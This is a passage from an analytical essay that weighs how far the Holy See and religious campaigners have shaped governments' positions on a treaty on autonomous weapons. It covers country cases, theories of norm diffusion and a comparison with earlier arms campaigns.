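Italy was probably taking part in a wider western European shift that owed little to the pope. Campaigners listed France, a strictly secular state with nuclear weapons, among the firm opponents of a treaty in 2020. By 2023 it was ready to negotiate measures without deciding their legal form, and in 2025 it sponsored Brazil's joint paper. Germany's governing parties had promised after the 2021 election to work for a ban on weapons entirely outside human control.

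The Philippines is a more promising case. About four in five Filipinos are Catholic, and the country is a military ally of the United States. Three other American allies in the region, Australia, Japan and South Korea, opposed a binding instrument in April 2025, so judging by the alliance alone, one would expect the Philippines to oppose it too. The Philippines was not among the supporters of a ban in 2020, but it hosted a meeting of 26 Indo-Pacific countries on autonomous weapons in 2023 and co-sponsored the UN resolution in 2025.

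Religion may have helped shape the Philippines' position, but Indonesia and Malaysia, which have Muslim majorities, also want legal rules on autonomous weapons, which suggests other reasons. In 2024, according to *The Political Landscape*, the Philippines argued that these weapons could make governments readier to use force and could worsen existing conflicts. That is a practical worry for a country that has a maritime dispute with China, a far stronger power, and builds few advanced weapons of its own.

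Austria has done more than any other government to keep autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda. It called for a ban in April 2018, joined Brazil and Chile that year in recommending negotiations, introduced the 2023 resolution and hosted the 2024 Vienna conference. About half its population is Catholic, but its neutrality and its leading role in the campaigns against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons may also explain its position. Ireland, which is also neutral and has a larger share of Catholics, had not called for a ban by 2020. Austria and the Holy See have long worked on the same side, and Austria may have influenced the Holy See as much as the Holy See influenced Austria.

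Argentina shows how little a pope's nationality can matter. It joined the call for a ban in December 2016, when an Argentine was pope, but abstained on the UN resolution nine years later. The abstention looks like part of a broader change in foreign policy under President Javier Milei, who has aligned the country closely with Washington and Israel. On the same day, only Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Argentina was also one of nine countries to oppose a resolution requiring human control over nuclear command systems.

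The American government also moved toward opposition. Human Rights Watch (2024) did not name it among the countries that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained, but it voted against the 2025 one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that it also opposed two broader resolutions on military AI in November 2025. Between the 2024 and 2025 votes, President Trump returned to office and the cardinals elected the first American pope, and the change of president evidently had more influence on the American position.

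### Looking for a trace

No government appears to have cited a pope or a bishops' conference as its reason for changing position on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which has followed governments' positions since 2013, urged undecided states in May 2026 to take the Vatican into account. It did not name a state that had done so, though an example could have helped its campaign to persuade the others.

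Shared phrases are easier to find, but most have several possible sources. The 2025 UN resolution warned that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for conflict and spread to armed groups. Archbishop Tomasi had raised both dangers by 2014, but so had secular campaigners. Austria drafted the resolution after years of hearing the same arguments from many delegations.

In April 2018 the African Group told the expert group that handing life-and-death decisions to machines was "against public conscience". The Holy See's delegation also appealed to the public conscience at that meeting. Both could have taken the phrase from the Convention's preamble.

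In 2021 Brazil, Mexico and Chile warned that delegating force to algorithms would "violate the principle of human dignity". All three countries had Catholic majorities, and the Holy See's case centred on dignity. But Human Rights Watch and the UN expert Christof Heyns had made the argument before the Holy See did, and dignity is as much a principle of human rights law as of Catholic teaching.

Francis's best-known sentence, that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, also had a precedent among governments. Twenty months earlier, in October 2022, Indonesia had told the General Assembly that "machines should not kill people".

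The only phrase that clearly passed from campaigners into a government's policy is "meaningful human control", which the Dutch adopted after PAX and others had promoted it. The Holy See took up the phrase afterwards. Pope Leo has added that control must be "self-aware". Hardly anybody else uses that term, so its influence would be much easier to trace. If it appears in a draft treaty in 2027 or 2028, the Holy See will be the obvious source.

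Diplomats' accounts give little evidence of whether the Holy See changed governments' positions. The most favourable one from any of the weapons talks is Tomasi's praise of his own delegation at Dublin in 2008. Private conversations may have mattered more than the public record shows, since the Holy See has ambassadors in most capitals and a foreign minister persuaded in private would not necessarily announce it.

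### What scholars would expect

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) gives the standard account of how such campaigns succeed. Activists first persuade a few governments. Once about a third of the world's states have accepted the new norm, many others follow quickly, more to look respectable than because they have been persuaded. The landmine ban fits this pattern. About 60 states supported it by May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty that December.

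Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons passed a third of the world's states several years ago, but the largest military powers have not followed. Finnemore and Sikkink's work helps explain this. They argue that for a standard to spread, its early supporters must include "critical" states, those without which the standard makes little sense. France and Britain, which made landmines, agreed to ban them before most other governments did. France has shifted its position on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not accepted binding limits on what they may build.

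The account also suggests that the Holy See's influence is more likely to be found early in the campaign. It was among the first four states on the campaign's list, when one more supporter still mattered and governments had few arguments to choose from. By the time of Leo's encyclical, two-thirds of the world's countries already supported a binding instrument, and an undecided government that cared about its reputation could get the same reassurance from Brazil or the Red Cross.

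The political scientist Charli Carpenter argued in *"Lost" Causes* (2014) that which weapons campaigners take up depends heavily on a few well-connected organisations, whose decision to adopt an issue persuades others that it is worth their time. Robot arms control had academic advocates from 2009 but became a major campaign only after Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012. On this account the important organisations were secular. PAX, an early exception, had church roots but acted as a disarmament group and not on behalf of any church.

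Jeffrey Knopf examined American peace movements from the 1950s to the 1980s in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998). He found that protest could push presidents towards arms talks by threatening them at elections, strengthening their critics in Congress, or supplying ideas that government officials could use. His findings suggest that the nuclear freeze movement had more influence than the failure of its resolution implies. They provide less evidence that the bishops had influence, because Reagan's talks on long-range missiles opened in June 1982, the same month as the first draft of their letter.

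Knopf's first two mechanisms also fit the Dutch missile dispute, in which Christian Democrats worried about church members' votes and a handful of Christian Democrats could bring down the cabinet. Neither mechanism has worked for autonomous weapons, which have not drawn mass protests or made any government fear losing an election. The third is more plausible, because the Dutch advisers who read PAX's brief before recommending meaningful human control were the kind of officials Knopf had in mind.

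In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They thought campaigners had copied a strategy that did not fit. Landmines were a distinct type of weapon with visible victims, and armies could manage without them. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, its victims are hard to identify, and armies expect it to be extremely useful. This weakens one of the churches' main assets, their contact with survivors. Jesuits who worked with Cambodian amputees could bring them to meet ministers, but a survivor of a drone strike may never learn whether a person or a program chose the target.

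Scholars of Vatican diplomacy are more impressed by the Holy See's reach. Jodok Troy's *The Pope's own hand outstretched* (2018) describes its diplomacy as a hybrid because the Holy See acts both as a government and as a religious body that speaks to people in every country. It has sometimes used this position to great effect. At the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo, its delegation held up agreement for days over the wording on abortion, with support from several Latin American and Muslim governments. Such pressure can keep wording out of a text, but the Holy See wants governments to agree to rules on autonomous weapons.

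### How much influence is plausible

The evidence for influence is strongest in Latin America. Algeria, Costa Rica, Mexico, Chile and Nicaragua joined the call for a ban in the same week of April 2016 that the Holy See presented its working paper. All but Algeria had Catholic majorities. Five more Latin American countries joined at the Review Conference that December. The Holy See had explained its case to these governments for three years, in moral terms that many of their diplomats already knew.

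The co-sponsors of the 2025 UN resolution are a less obvious hint of religious influence. Of the 21 from outside Latin America, nine (43%) had Catholic majorities: Austria, Belgium, Cabo Verde, Ireland, Kiribati, Liechtenstein, Malta, the Philippines and San Marino. Only about a fifth of all countries outside Latin America are mainly Catholic. The numbers are small, and most of these nine countries are tiny or neutral, but Protestant and Muslim countries of the same kind were less likely to co-sponsor. Sponsoring a resolution takes more commitment than voting for it, so religious influence could plausibly show up in sponsorship even if it is invisible in the votes.

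The timing in 2016 is weak evidence that the Holy See changed governments' positions. Governments announce positions on autonomous weapons at the Convention's meetings because that is where they discuss them, and officials usually prepare the statements beforehand. Costa Rica spoke on the same day the Holy See presented its paper, so its statement was probably already written. It had also abolished its army after the civil war of 1948 and backed every recent weapons ban, so it needed little persuading.

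David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, welcomed the encyclical in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* and wrote that the pope's views on war were solidly grounded in existing law. A government that accepts the pope's rules may therefore only be accepting what its own lawyers advise, which makes the pope's influence harder to identify. Few governments have agreed when the Holy See has asked for more than the law requires, such as a moratorium.

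No government is known to have dropped its opposition to a treaty because of the Holy See's arguments. The countries most exposed to papal teaching do not stand out as a group. Poland opposes a binding instrument, Italy wants one that Russia can veto, and the home countries of the last two popes both became less supportive between 2024 and 2025. Religious bodies probably had influence mainly by giving sympathetic governments arguments and support, especially before 2018, when few governments were sympathetic. This had some value, since a proposal with only five supporters can easily disappear.

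As far as the public record shows, no army has cancelled or limited an autonomous weapon in response to a religious appeal. Armies are instead moving toward using such weapons, and in September 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed to growing reports that they were already doing so in battle.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the four tests to this case and the four earlier ones.

| Case | Religious wording in an official text | Change in declared position | Vote or signature | Effect on the weapon |
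|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bishops' letter, 1983 | The Pentagon may have borrowed a phrase on sparing civilians, but for a policy it already had | None; NATO kept the option of first use | The House majority for a nuclear freeze existed before the letter | The limit of 50 MX missiles had other causes |
| Dutch missiles, 1977–1987 | None traced | From undecided to acceptance, against the churches' wishes | Six Christian Democrats voted against their own cabinet | The missiles never arrived, and Dutch forces lost four nuclear roles; church pressure contributed to both |
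| Cluster munitions, 2006–2008 | None traced to the Holy See | Norway and Britain changed, for mainly secular reasons | The Holy See helped to run the talks, but no signature is traceable to it | Members gave up their stocks; no documented link to religious pressure |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2013–2017 | The preamble credits "religious leaders", among others, for their efforts | No nuclear-armed state or NATO member changed | A petition by PAX and others helped to make the Dutch attend, and they voted no | None |
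| Autonomous weapons, 2013–2026 | PAX helped to bring "meaningful human control" into Dutch policy; nothing is clearly traceable to the Holy See | Several governments moved, but none is known to have given a religious reason | Support is strong in Latin America, where region and religion are impossible to separate | None known |
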